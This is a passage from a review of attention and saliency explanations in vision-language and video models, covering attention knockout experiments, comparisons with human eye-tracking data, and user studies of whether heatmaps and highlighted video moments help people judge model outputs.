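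Relations between objects may not be stored in the objects' own tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with still images of coloured squares, by copying tokens from one image into the model's processing of another. Copying only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer about which square was on which side, but copying the tokens of whole strips of the image, including the background, did. In these models, empty background that is bright on an attention map can therefore be part of the evidence for an answer about position.

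Zhang and colleagues then used attention weights to look for heads that combine information over time. Besides requiring a head to give enough weight to the video, they measured how many frames it effectively draws on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

where $p_t$ is frame $t$'s share of the head's attention to the video. A head that spreads its attention evenly over eight frames scores 8. One that puts 90% on a single frame and divides the rest evenly scores about 1.2. Heads counted as temporal if they drew on several frames that were far enough apart. By this definition, a head with one sharp peak, which looks most informative on a curve, is not a temporal head.

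Amplifying the output of these heads in layers 20 to 25 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on TempCompass from 73.6% to 76.0% with 16 frames, but only from 74.6% to 75.4% with 32. The same change raised accuracy by 0 and 0.4 points in the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision and lowered it by 0.8 and 1.0 points in the image-trained version. The weights may have identified some useful heads in Qwen2.5-VL, but the main results compare different layers, not different heads. Amplifying other heads in the same layers would better test whether the selected ones are special.

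### Damage from the intervention

Cutting links or erasing tokens gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, so an answer may change because the model malfunctions. The Keye-Video Team found a clear sign of this in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Links cut | Choices kept |
|---|---|
| Between frames, first 4 layers | 90.6% |
| Between video and text, first 4 layers | 82.5% |
| Both, first 4 layers | 60.0% |
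| Both, all 36 layers | 71.9% |

The last cut leaves the model unable to use the video at all, yet it changed fewer choices than cutting the same links in only the first four layers, so losing information can't explain the difference. The cause is unknown, but attention sinks may be involved. If only one kind of link is cut, video tokens can still put spare attention on text or on earlier frames, but cutting both keeps all their attention within the frame. The Keye-Video Team lists extra sink or register tokens among the possible remedies. Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate image encoder, showed no such effect and kept 91.2% of its choices when the team cut both kinds of link in the first six layers.

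Replacing tokens can do similar damage. In a video-trained LLaVA-NeXT model with 34 billion parameters, replacing 100 random tokens lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 70 points, replacing the object's tokens lowered it by 88, and replacing 13 register-like tokens lowered it by 98. Zhang and colleagues present the larger models as confirming their results, but on these questions, the drop after replacing the object's tokens is weak evidence of the object's particular importance.

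A model can avoid such damage, even with most of its links cut, if the right ones remain. When Kim and colleagues kept only the 42% of links that they had identified as important in tests, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% on TVBench, compared with 51.5% with all links open. With a random 42% of links, it scored 40.1%.

Knockout requires access to a model's internals, so all of these experiments used open models, none with more than 34 billion parameters. Most used 4 to 16 frames, and longer videos may give weaker results. When Kim and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA3-7B on long videos with 8 and 24 frames, the same layers mattered, but the cuts had less effect. They suggest this was because the wording of the questions gave more clues to the answers and fewer of the frames were relevant.

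The experiments also mostly measured a single word or option letter. When Kim and colleagues let their model write longer descriptions, each new verb depended more on earlier verbs and less directly on the video. In a sentence such as "a boy swings a bat and runs to the bases", much of the video's influence on "runs" may come through the word "swings". A heatmap for "runs" would not show that indirect influence.

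## Comparing model attention with human gaze

People often judge a heatmap by whether it is bright where they would have looked. Researchers have measured this agreement by recording where people look and comparing the recordings with attention weights. The comparison is easier than attention knockout because it doesn't require changing the model or its input. For the same reason, it can't show whether the output depended on the regions that both people and the model attend to.

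### Recording where people look

An eye tracker films the eyes and works out where on the screen they point, hundreds or thousands of times per second. Software then picks out the fixations, the short periods when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers make a map by marking the fixations on the image and blurring each mark to account for the small area that a person sees sharply around it.

Eye tracking is expensive, so Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) used a mouse instead in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed about 800 online workers blurred photographs, each with a question and its answer. The workers rubbed parts of the image with the mouse to sharpen them, trying to reveal only what someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals.

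The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient for a person, which eye tracking alone can't establish. But the method records what a worker thinks another person needs to see, not where the worker's own eyes went. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) argues that mouse data are noisy and don't agree well with fixations. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which mouse data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15.

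### Comparing two maps

Das and colleagues reduced each map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells by brightness, and correlated the human and model rankings. This measure ignores how concentrated the attention is. For example, cell values of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 have the same order as values of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so their rank correlation is 1.

People don't fully agree with one another either, and their agreement serves as a ceiling. In this study it was 0.623. The best attention map from the two question-answering models scored 0.264. A program that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely scored 0.497, although it had no access to the question. (Its output is a saliency map in the older sense, a map of what catches the eye.)

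Much of that program's advantage came from centre bias. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, partly because photographers put their subject there and partly because many experiments have viewers start by looking at the centre. A map with only a bright centre correlated at 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the program's. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the centre. The best model then scored 0.114 and the program −0.063.

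Lai and colleagues criticise this correction because it discards cases selectively. A map with a bright centre is almost certain to do badly on images chosen because people focused elsewhere. After the correction, there is no longer evidence that the program matched people better than the models did, but a result of 0.114 hardly shows that the models matched people well.

A partial correlation controls for the centre without discarding images:

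$$r_{mh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mc}\, r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mc}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's map, $h$ is the human map, and $c$ is the centre map, which shows where people look on other images. If $m$ correlates at 0.22 with $h$ and 0.55 with $c$, and $h$ correlates at 0.23 with $c$, the partial correlation between $m$ and $h$ controlling for $c$ is about 0.115. This means roughly half of the apparent agreement between the model and human maps came from centre bias.

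### Captioning models and 49 viewers

The partial correlation considerably changes the results of a much newer study. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models on the same data. Each paired an image encoder, either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with a caption decoder, either a recurrent network (LSTM) or a transformer. The LSTM versions work much like the 2015 captioning system of Xu and colleagues. The researchers also tested two large pretrained models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

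The study tracked the eyes of 49 people viewing 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the "describe" task, 22 viewers described the scene. In the "social" task, 27 viewers picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The four trained models learned to write captions for both tasks.

For each image, the researchers averaged a model's attention over all the words of its caption and computed the rank correlation between this average and each viewer's fixation map. For models with many heads, they chose the head that best matched human gaze on four fifths of the images and scored it on the rest. These models' scores therefore describe only their most human-like head.

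Agreement between pairs of viewers was only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the describe task. The table gives each score as a percentage of that agreement, before and after controlling for the centre.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre controlled | Describe, centre controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN + transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
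| ViT + transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on other images | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The percentages can look more impressive than they are. Agreement between two people isn't the highest possible score, because a map averaged over many people usually predicts one person's gaze better than another person's map does. In the describe task, the average gaze on other images, which contains no information about the image being viewed, matched or beat every model before the correction. In the social task, a map that only marked the people in the photograph beat every model, even after the correction. A model could therefore score well by finding the people, regardless of how it used that information.

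All four trained models still matched human gaze after the correction, so their maps contain information about the particular image. The decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in agreement across viewers, compared with 9% for the encoder. However, the two decoders also differed in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not be the cause of the difference.

The LSTM models' attention matched where people looked but was much more spread out. Human gaze was about as concentrated as attention spread evenly over 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the describe task. The equivalent was 91 to 148 patches for the transformer decoders and about 195 of the 196 patches for the LSTM decoders. The LSTM models' averaged weights were therefore almost equal, but they still scored well because rank correlation depends on the order of the weights, not the size of the differences between them.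 The weights for single words may be more concentrated. If they aren't, the weighted sum is close to a plain average, and the match with human gaze has little effect on the caption.

Christian and colleagues also found that blurring the attention maps raised their scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. Blurring doesn't change the model, so part of any score depends on how the researcher draws the map.

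The LSTM models' attention best predicted where people looked, but it changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. The average human maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.66, the LSTM models' maps at 0.75 and 0.77, and the transformer models' maps at 0.34 and 0.35.

A comparison with brain scans gave a different ranking again. The attention maps predicted activity in eight people's visual areas. The encoder affected how well they did so, but the decoder had no overall effect. Prediction was weakest in the parietal cortex, which researchers associate with choosing where to attend. This may be because participants had to keep their eyes on the centre and say whether they had seen each picture before.

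A model's answers can also predict human gaze better than its attention weights do. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B which points they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object or to memorise the scene. When the object was present, the search points correlated with human gaze at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma. When it was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40, so the models could partly predict where people expect to find things.

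Maps made from the same models' attention weights matched human gaze less closely, even though Zhang chose the layers for their fit with gaze on pilot images and removed two sink positions. The attention maps still matched gaze from the same task better than gaze from the other task. Zhang warns that behavioural alignment "does not imply mechanistic equivalence".

### Early frames in memorable videos

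Gaze is harder to use for temporal attention. Someone watching a video sees every frame for the same length of time, so eye tracking doesn't directly show which frames mattered to them. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues instead measured how closely viewers' gaze agreed in each frame.

Their model predicts how memorable a video is, meaning the share of people who recognise it when they see it again. It takes five frames from each three-second clip in the Memento10K dataset and seven from each seven-second clip in VideoMem. It uses joint attention over all the frames, so summing the weights within each frame gives a curve of attention over time. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 20 people, ten per dataset, as each watched 140 different videos and pressed a key when a video repeated.

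The model's spatial maps matched human gaze well. In both datasets, the map was brighter at a place where people looked than at another place about 89% of the time. On average, a map's score against gaze on its own video was higher than 83% of its scores against gaze on other videos for Memento10K, and 89% for VideoMem. A map with only a bright centre reached 76% and 68%, so centre bias explains much of the match on Memento10K but less on VideoMem.

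Viewers' gazes were most similar at the start of the video and diverged later. The model's attention was also highest near the start. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model learned to attend to what most viewers look at early in the video.

The model gave the opening frames high weights because of their content, not just their position. When the researchers reversed the frames but left the position codes in their usual order, the high weights moved with the original opening frames to the end. A pure position bias, which some video-language models show, would have kept the peak at the start. In Video-LLaVA, the peak did stay at the start when researchers blacked out the most attended frame. Motion doesn't explain the peak, because it was strongest around the middle of the videos. Something else in the opening frames attracted the weights, perhaps a clearer view of the subject.

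The decline in agreement between human viewers also has an alternative explanation. Viewers saw a fixation cross before each video, so they all started by looking at the same point. Kumar and colleagues checked a subset of videos whose opening frames drew the eye away from the centre, and found that agreement in this subset was even higher and still declined. But viewers who were still looking where the cross had been would also agree, wherever the interesting part of the frame was.

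Even if both curves reflect content, the model's curve measures how much weight it gives each frame, while the human curve measures whether people look at the same part of the frame. Two averages that both decline over five or seven points are weak evidence of a shared cause. The evidence would be stronger if the model's attention peaked later in the same videos where viewers' agreement peaked later. Testing whether the memorability score depends on the early frames would still require removing them.

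### The order in which people look

People look at different parts of a still image in sequence. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2022) uses this sequence to examine whether attention follows the steps needed to answer a question. For example, to decide whether there is a bag to the left of the girl wearing jeans, one can look for the jeans, then the girl, then the bag.

Twenty people wearing headsets with eye trackers read each question, viewed the image for three seconds and then answered. The researchers divided each question into steps and used the dataset's labels to draw boxes around the objects that each step required. They scored a map $A$ on a box $B$ by how much brighter it was there than in the image as a whole:

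$$\text{score}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \frac{A(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the map's average brightness and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A score of 0 means the box is no brighter than average.

In the first second, people looked mostly near the centre and their scores were low. In the next second, they focused on the objects needed for the early steps. In the last second, those who answered correctly moved on to the objects needed for the later steps, while the gaze of those who answered wrongly became less accurate.

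The models showed no such progression. Chen and colleagues tested three designs that produce several attention maps per question. In one, the first map already matched the objects of the fourth step, and the later maps added little. In the other two, every map best matched the objects of the third or fourth step.

The models may still have carried out the earlier steps. People see sharply in only one small area at a time, so they have to move their eyes to compare objects, whereas a model receives all the regions at once and can relate them without attending to each in turn. But the result means that a series of attention maps from these models shouldn't be read as a record of successive steps in their reasoning.

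The models in that study are old, but Zhang's newer ones also failed to reproduce the order of human fixations during search. When the object was absent, their lists of points matched that order hardly better than shuffled lists did. The match was better when the task was to memorise the scene. Unlike a person searching, Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been.

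### What agreement with gaze proves

Agreement with gaze is good evidence that a map is plausible, since people will probably find a map reasonable if it marks what they look at, but it isn't enough to show that the map is faithful. Human gaze and model attention can both fall on a region because it contains a face or lies near the centre, even if the model's answer depends on something else. For example, the LSTM models' weights are nearly equal, so their maps could match gaze without having much influence on the output.

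A map can disagree with human gaze and still be faithful to the model. If a classifier recognises tennis from the court, a faithful map will highlight the court, while most viewers look at the players. The map would score badly against gaze because it shows the model's dependence on the background. Judging explanations by their agreement with people would favour a map that hides this dependence.

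Agreement between model attention and human gaze can support a claim of faithfulness when an intervention shows that the weights on the shared regions affect the output. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this kind in one question-answering model. Replacing the learned attention weights with random ones lowered accuracy by 7.39%, and putting the weight on the objects needed for the answer raised it by 8.00%. The model could therefore use attention to the right objects, but this doesn't show that it did so for any particular correct answer. The researchers also found correct answers with attention on the wrong objects. One likely reason is that some answers are so common that a model can guess them without the image.

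People looked more at the right objects when they answered correctly. On steps that required reading off an attribute such as colour, their gaze scored 4.17 on average for correct answers and 2.03 for incorrect ones. For the models with attention over a plain grid, a map's score correlated negatively with the model's performance on four of the eight kinds of step. The correlation was higher for attention over detected objects, at about 0.3 on the attribute questions.

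### Training models on human attention

One reply is that human attention is valuable even if agreement proves little, because training a model to match it can improve the model. Salamatian and colleagues tested this with 4,638 gaze maps from people answering yes-or-no questions about charts. They trained models on the answers while also penalising differences between the model's attention $A$ and the gaze map $G$:

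$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(G_i - A_i)^2}{1.1 - G_i}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual training loss for text. An error of the same size costs eleven times as much where gaze is strongest ($G_i = 1$) as where nobody looked ($G_i = 0$).

Accuracy rose by 1.19, 1.54 and 2.56 percentage points in three models compared with training on text alone. In the fourth, which had already been trained extensively on charts, the gain was 0.18 points and not statistically significant. The attention maps also moved closer to human gaze, which Salamatian and colleagues say makes them more interpretable. Similarly, *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that training on gaze in first-person video improved a model's performance on its tasks and raised the share of its ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area from 42% to 68%.

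The improvement in accuracy is a benefit, but the closer match with human gaze is no longer independent evidence about the model, because the model was trained directly to produce it. The closer match may make the attention maps easier to read without making them more faithful.

The benefit of using human gaze also depends on the task and the method. Lai and colleagues found that training on gaze slightly improved the outlining of prominent objects but added little to action recognition. On 47 sports test videos, replacing the network's own attention with human gaze raised accuracy from 83.0% to 91.5%, while training the network to imitate gaze left it at 83.0%. In another version of the network, the same training lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 61.7%.

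Chen and colleagues found that an earlier method of training on human-like attention lowered one model's accuracy from 51.3% to 50.0%. Their own method, which trained the model on the objects and the type of operation at each step, raised accuracy to 53.5%. When they kept the objects but left out the operations, accuracy was only 50.3%. Training the model to attend to the right objects therefore did not improve accuracy unless it was also trained on which operation to perform.

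Sarch, Campbell and colleagues ran the most informative controls in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026). They recorded gaze in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted or searched. They then gave a large model each image and question, usually with a list of fixations, and the model wrote out reasoning in which every step named a point in the image. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on this reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze.

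The measure was how much better the model's points predicted human fixations than a uniform map did, in bits per fixation. On this measure, two halves of the human data predicted each other at 1.97 bits.

| Use of gaze in the written reasoning | Accuracy, before → after reinforcement learning | Match with gaze, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% → 68.8% | 0.71 → 0.99 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trial | 55.8% → not tested | 0.01 → not tested |
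| Every fixation | 55.9% → 65.3% | 1.04 → 1.03 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% → 67.3% | 0.82 → 0.99 |
| Fixations as a guide, with other points allowed | 65.3% → 68.8% | 0.84 → 1.15 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model that copied every fixation matched human gaze best but was no more accurate than the model given fixations from the wrong trial. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, improved the match with gaze from 0.71 to 0.99 in the model that had never received gaze data.

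Using fixations as a guide improved accuracy slightly at first, but not after reinforcement learning. The guided model did match human gaze most closely, and the points in its output corresponded more reliably to its descriptions of them. Sarch and colleagues measured these written points, not the model's internal attention, so the improvement doesn't show that its attention maps became more faithful.

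## User studies: what people conclude from highlighted regions and moments

Developers often show a heatmap next to a prediction, hoping people will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption behind saliency maps and says there is little evidence for it. Masking, knockout and gaze experiments can't test the assumption, because they examine the map and the model but not the person reading the map. User studies do test the reader, but they measure several different things, often under the same name.

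For example, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, describe a photo of a dump truck and the question "What kind of truck is this?" The model answers "pickup", although its attention map is bright on the truck. A researcher could use this case to measure at least five things:

| Measure | What the person does |
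|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates how clear or useful the map is |
| Trust | Says how reliable the model seems, or decides whether to accept its answer |
| Prediction of the output | Says what the model will answer for another photo |
| Detection of errors | Says whether the model gets this photo right |
| Joint performance | Names the truck, with the model's help |

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Someone may believe the model's answer, "pickup", because the map seems clear, while someone else may ignore both the map and the model and name the truck correctly from the photo. Some studies test only the more basic question of whether people can read a map. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps and said which object the model was focusing on. This doesn't show whether they learn anything true about the model from the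 map.

### Judging whether the model is right

Ray and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people predict when a model will answer incorrectly. Unlike most user studies of heatmaps, theirs used actual attention weights. The model had four transformer layers with 12 heads each, and the map showed the last layer's weights averaged over all heads and tokens. Online workers saw a photo and a question, with or without the map, and earned a bonus for correctly guessing whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

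| Shown with the photo and question | Workers' accuracy | Expected success when the model was right | Expected success when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 50.4% |
| Selected attention head and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 39.6% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 44.9% |

Workers who saw the attention map tended to trust the model when the map covered the relevant area. Ray and colleagues measured this relevance by correlating each map with the maps that people had made with a mouse for Das and colleagues. Relevance was almost unrelated to correctness, though the workers' rule was sensible. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Mann and colleagues similarly found that a map's shape doesn't predict correctness.

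Making the maps more human-like didn't solve the problem. A network trained to imitate human attention produced maps whose average correlation with human maps was 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. By the workers' rule, such maps would make both kinds of answer more convincing.

The error maps in the table come from a separate network, which Ray and colleagues trained to predict when the question-answering model would fail. They used Grad-CAM to mark the regions behind a prediction of failure. With these maps, workers became better at telling successes from failures. The gap between the last two columns grew from about 13 points to 20, so workers hadn't just become more suspicious of the model in general. The paper's abstract describes the result as a 30% improvement, but overall accuracy rose by only about three points.

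The failure-predicting network was right about 70% of the time. Workers who followed its predictions would probably have done better than those who read its maps, but no group saw the predictions without the maps.

The experiment is also limited because workers predicted success without seeing the model's answer. Most people who saw "pickup" next to a dump truck would notice the mistake without any map. The results are therefore better evidence about anticipating errors than about checking a finished answer.

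Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, drew a broader conclusion from a less direct test. They assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. One group saw only a bird classifier's predictions, and each of the other eight also saw one kind of explanation. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

Akula and Zhu measured trust as the share of correctly classified images that a person expected the model to get right, and used a matching score for the images it got wrong. They combined the two scores into a measure of reliance. Under the definitions in the table above, their trust and reliance measures are both closer to error detection than to trust. The five groups that saw heatmaps did not differ significantly on either measure from the group that saw no explanations. People did significantly better with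 explanations based on named concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the image that would have altered the prediction.

The five saliency-map methods were CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network with no attention layers, so it had no attention weights to display. The title therefore claims more than the study tested. Akula and Zhu wanted to study cases where attention is faithful, but they relied on earlier work on saliency maps as evidence of faithfulness and did not test whether the maps they showed were faithful.

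The null result is also hard to interpret by itself, because a study with about 20 people per group could have missed a moderate effect and the paper gives no figures for trust or reliance. For satisfaction, it reports that people rated the heatmaps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. Those ratings are strong evidence that these participants disliked these heatmaps. For attention weights, Ray and colleagues' result is the better evidence, although it covers only one small model from 2021.

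### Where saliency maps help

User studies of saliency maps have had mixed results overall. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, excluding videos and self-reported trust. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 14 found a harmful effect and 33 found no effect. A study can count in all three groups, and the counts don't measure the size of the effects. About half of the 68 studies reported no statistical analysis of human performance.

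Heatmaps helped most clearly when people had to find a bias in the model. They made participants more likely to notice that a model relied on something irrelevant and less likely to recommend it, although participants didn't reject it completely. Heatmaps suit this task well because they can reveal a bias by highlighting the background.

Maps helped much less when people had to classify the image themselves. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped people classify everyday objects, and maps usually failed to help medical experts. Some apparent benefits came from using random guessing as the baseline. Maps consistently helped when used as teaching material, for example to show people which features separate two similar species before testing them without maps.

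*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 participants studied a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new images. One group trained with explanations and another without. A control group saw maps of the parts of each image that catch the eye, computed without the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than the group that had no explanations.

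Müller describes three studies by Colin and colleagues (2022) that also asked people to predict a classifier's decisions. Saliency maps helped people detect a bias and learn how the classifier separated two kinds of leaf. They didn't help people understand why it confused two species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Ray and colleagues had the same problem with attention weights.

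*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller benefit. Its 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo they could study 12 similar examples and the network's results on them, and half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples. The maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, which is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photos. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

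Across all groups, participants expected the network to succeed 67.3% of the time, but it succeeded on only 42.9% of the photos. They predicted its successes fairly well but failed to predict more than half of its errors. The maps changed which features people thought mattered to the network. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named as important were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. Participants who saw maps also mentioned the background and colour less. If the network had been sensitive to brightness or contrast, which don't belong to any one region, a map could have drawn people's attention away from the real cause. Alqaraawi and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

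People may ignore a saliency map when they can do the task without understanding the model. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photos of faces. Seeing the model's estimate made people more accurate. Adding a saliency map, which highlights parts of the face but doesn't show how many years to add, didn't significantly change their accuracy or their trust. This was true of maps from an accurate model, maps from an inaccurate one and random maps.

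### Trust follows the look of the map

A convincing map can raise trust even when the output stays the same. *Taking a HINT* showed this with two captioning models, one of them tuned to rely on regions that people consider relevant.

 

*Taking a HINT* (2019) asked 42 online workers to compare explanations from the original and tuned models for identical captions and say which model seemed more trustworthy. They chose the tuned model in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. Since the captions were the same, the explanations must account for the preference. That preference was reasonable if the tuned model depended on the highlighted regions, but the workers had no way to check this.

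Maps can also lower trust. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) showed participants Grad-CAM heatmaps described as the AI's attention. Participants judged from images whether a person was obese or drowsy. Some decided whether to hand each case to the AI before seeing its answer, which the researchers call reliance. Others saw the answer first and then accepted or rejected it, termed compliance.

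Maehigashi and colleagues found that in the harder of their two tasks, detecting drowsiness, merely displaying a heatmap lowered trust, while maps that other people had rated as easier to interpret raised it. Participants in a preliminary experiment were more accurate than the AI on both tasks, so lower trust wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers measured how trust changed but didn't check whether it changed when the AI was wrong.

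An explanation can also make people more confident without improving their judgment. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), users who saw explanations were consistently more confident in their correct predictions of the system's performance than users who didn't. When the system was wrong, users who said they relied more on the explanations also predicted its performance more accurately. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, because people who are good at spotting errors may also be better at using explanations.

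A newer approach is to have a language model describe the map in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience with such explanations gained the most.

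Truss and colleagues measured what people thought they understood, but did not test whether they could predict the vision model's behavior or catch its errors. The language model received the picture of the explanation and some background information as input. If a heatmap is unfaithful, a fluent description of it could make people more likely to believe a wrong account of the vision model.

### Marked moments in a video

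The most informative user study of temporal explanations is *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), which tested how well people worked with a system that answers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. The researchers built the system from a network that labels the actions, objects and locations in each frame and a probabilistic model that combines the labels over time.

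In the explanation, bars under the video's progress bar marked the relevant segments, and clicking a bar jumped to that segment. Next to the video, the system listed scores for the action, object and location, and the three most likely combinations. Neither the bars nor the scores were attention weights, but viewers learn much the same thing from the bars as from the peaks of a temporal attention curve.

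The researchers recruited 160 online workers and divided them into four groups. Each worker answered 20 questions about four videos and could watch as much of each video as they liked. Three groups saw the system's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions. For the group with inaccurate explanations, the researchers kept the system's answers but swapped in bars and scores from other questions, and checked that these weren't helpful by accident.

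| Group | Errors, against answers alone | Time, against answers alone | Agreement with the system, against answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not applicable |
| Answers and accurate explanations | Fewer | Faster | Higher |
| Answers and inaccurate explanations | More | Faster | Lower |

The system's answers alone didn't significantly improve people's performance, but accurate explanations did, and inaccurate explanations were worse than none. This result is better evidence of usefulness than a preference rating because it shows that people made fewer mistakes when the explanations matched the system's reasoning.

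Nourani and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a loss of trust. Workers with inaccurate explanations answered quickly and often rejected correct answers rather than blindly following the system. But agreement alone can't distinguish distrust from a failed search. If the bars led workers to the wrong part of the video, they might have missed the orange and answered "no", whatever they thought of the system.

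High agreement isn't always good either, because a person who answered every question correctly would have agreed with this system only 80% of the time. The study reports only total errors, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching the system's four mistakes.

The explanations had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the system was, or on how well they predicted its answers to 20 new questions. One likely reason is that workers saw the correct answer after each of the first 20 questions, so they could count the system's mistakes instead of inferring its accuracy from the explanations. In an earlier image experiment by the same group, people who saw nonsensical explanations did underestimate a simulated classifier's accuracy.

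Nourani and colleagues also cite their separate study of the order in which people see a system's right and wrong predictions. That order affected people's understanding of the system and their performance more than the explanations did. A user who sees three correct predictions first may therefore judge the same temporal curve differently from a user who sees three wrong ones first.

### How accurate a marked moment has to be

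Swapping in an explanation from another question is an extreme test. A real temporal explanation is more likely to be partly right. It might mark the end of a movement but miss the start. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested such cases with line charts instead of videos. They simulated an AI that sorted the charts into two classes by a pattern at a known time, so they knew exactly which stretch an accurate explanation should highlight.

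Each of 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. Their predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small errors in a temporal explanation may therefore do little harm, although the study didn't establish how large an error must be to cause harm.

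Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's classifications much better than chance. Some who predicted them well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. They had learned enough from the marked moments to guess the class, but misunderstood what the moments meant. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, which is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. Users rarely know how correct an explanation is.

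### Drawing the movement itself

A bar under a video can mark a segment, but viewers must still work out what happened in it. In *TraCE*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to show what happened by drawing the movement. Their method tracks points through the training videos, groups similar paths and treats each group as a concept, such as a leftward push. A classifier then predicts the action from these movement concepts and from concepts for objects and scenes.

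The drawn path is a typical path from the concept's group, placed where Grad-CAM finds the strongest response, so it may not match the path of anything in the video on screen. A viewer could easily mistake it for a tracing of the actual movement.

Fifty people compared explanations that draw motion trajectories with three alternatives and said which better helped them understand the model's prediction. At least 93% of responses favoured the trajectories over explanations based on body poses or on verbal descriptions of motion, and about 78% favoured them over heatmaps with concept labels. The videos came from sets chosen for their emphasis on motion, which gives trajectories an advantage.

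In a second task, participants rated how well a concept matched the movement in four clips that activated it strongly. As a control, Lee and colleagues sometimes replaced the concept with a random one of the same type:

| Type of concept | Rating of the actual concept (1 to 5) | Rating of a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Body pose | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Verbal description | 2.27 | 1.86 |

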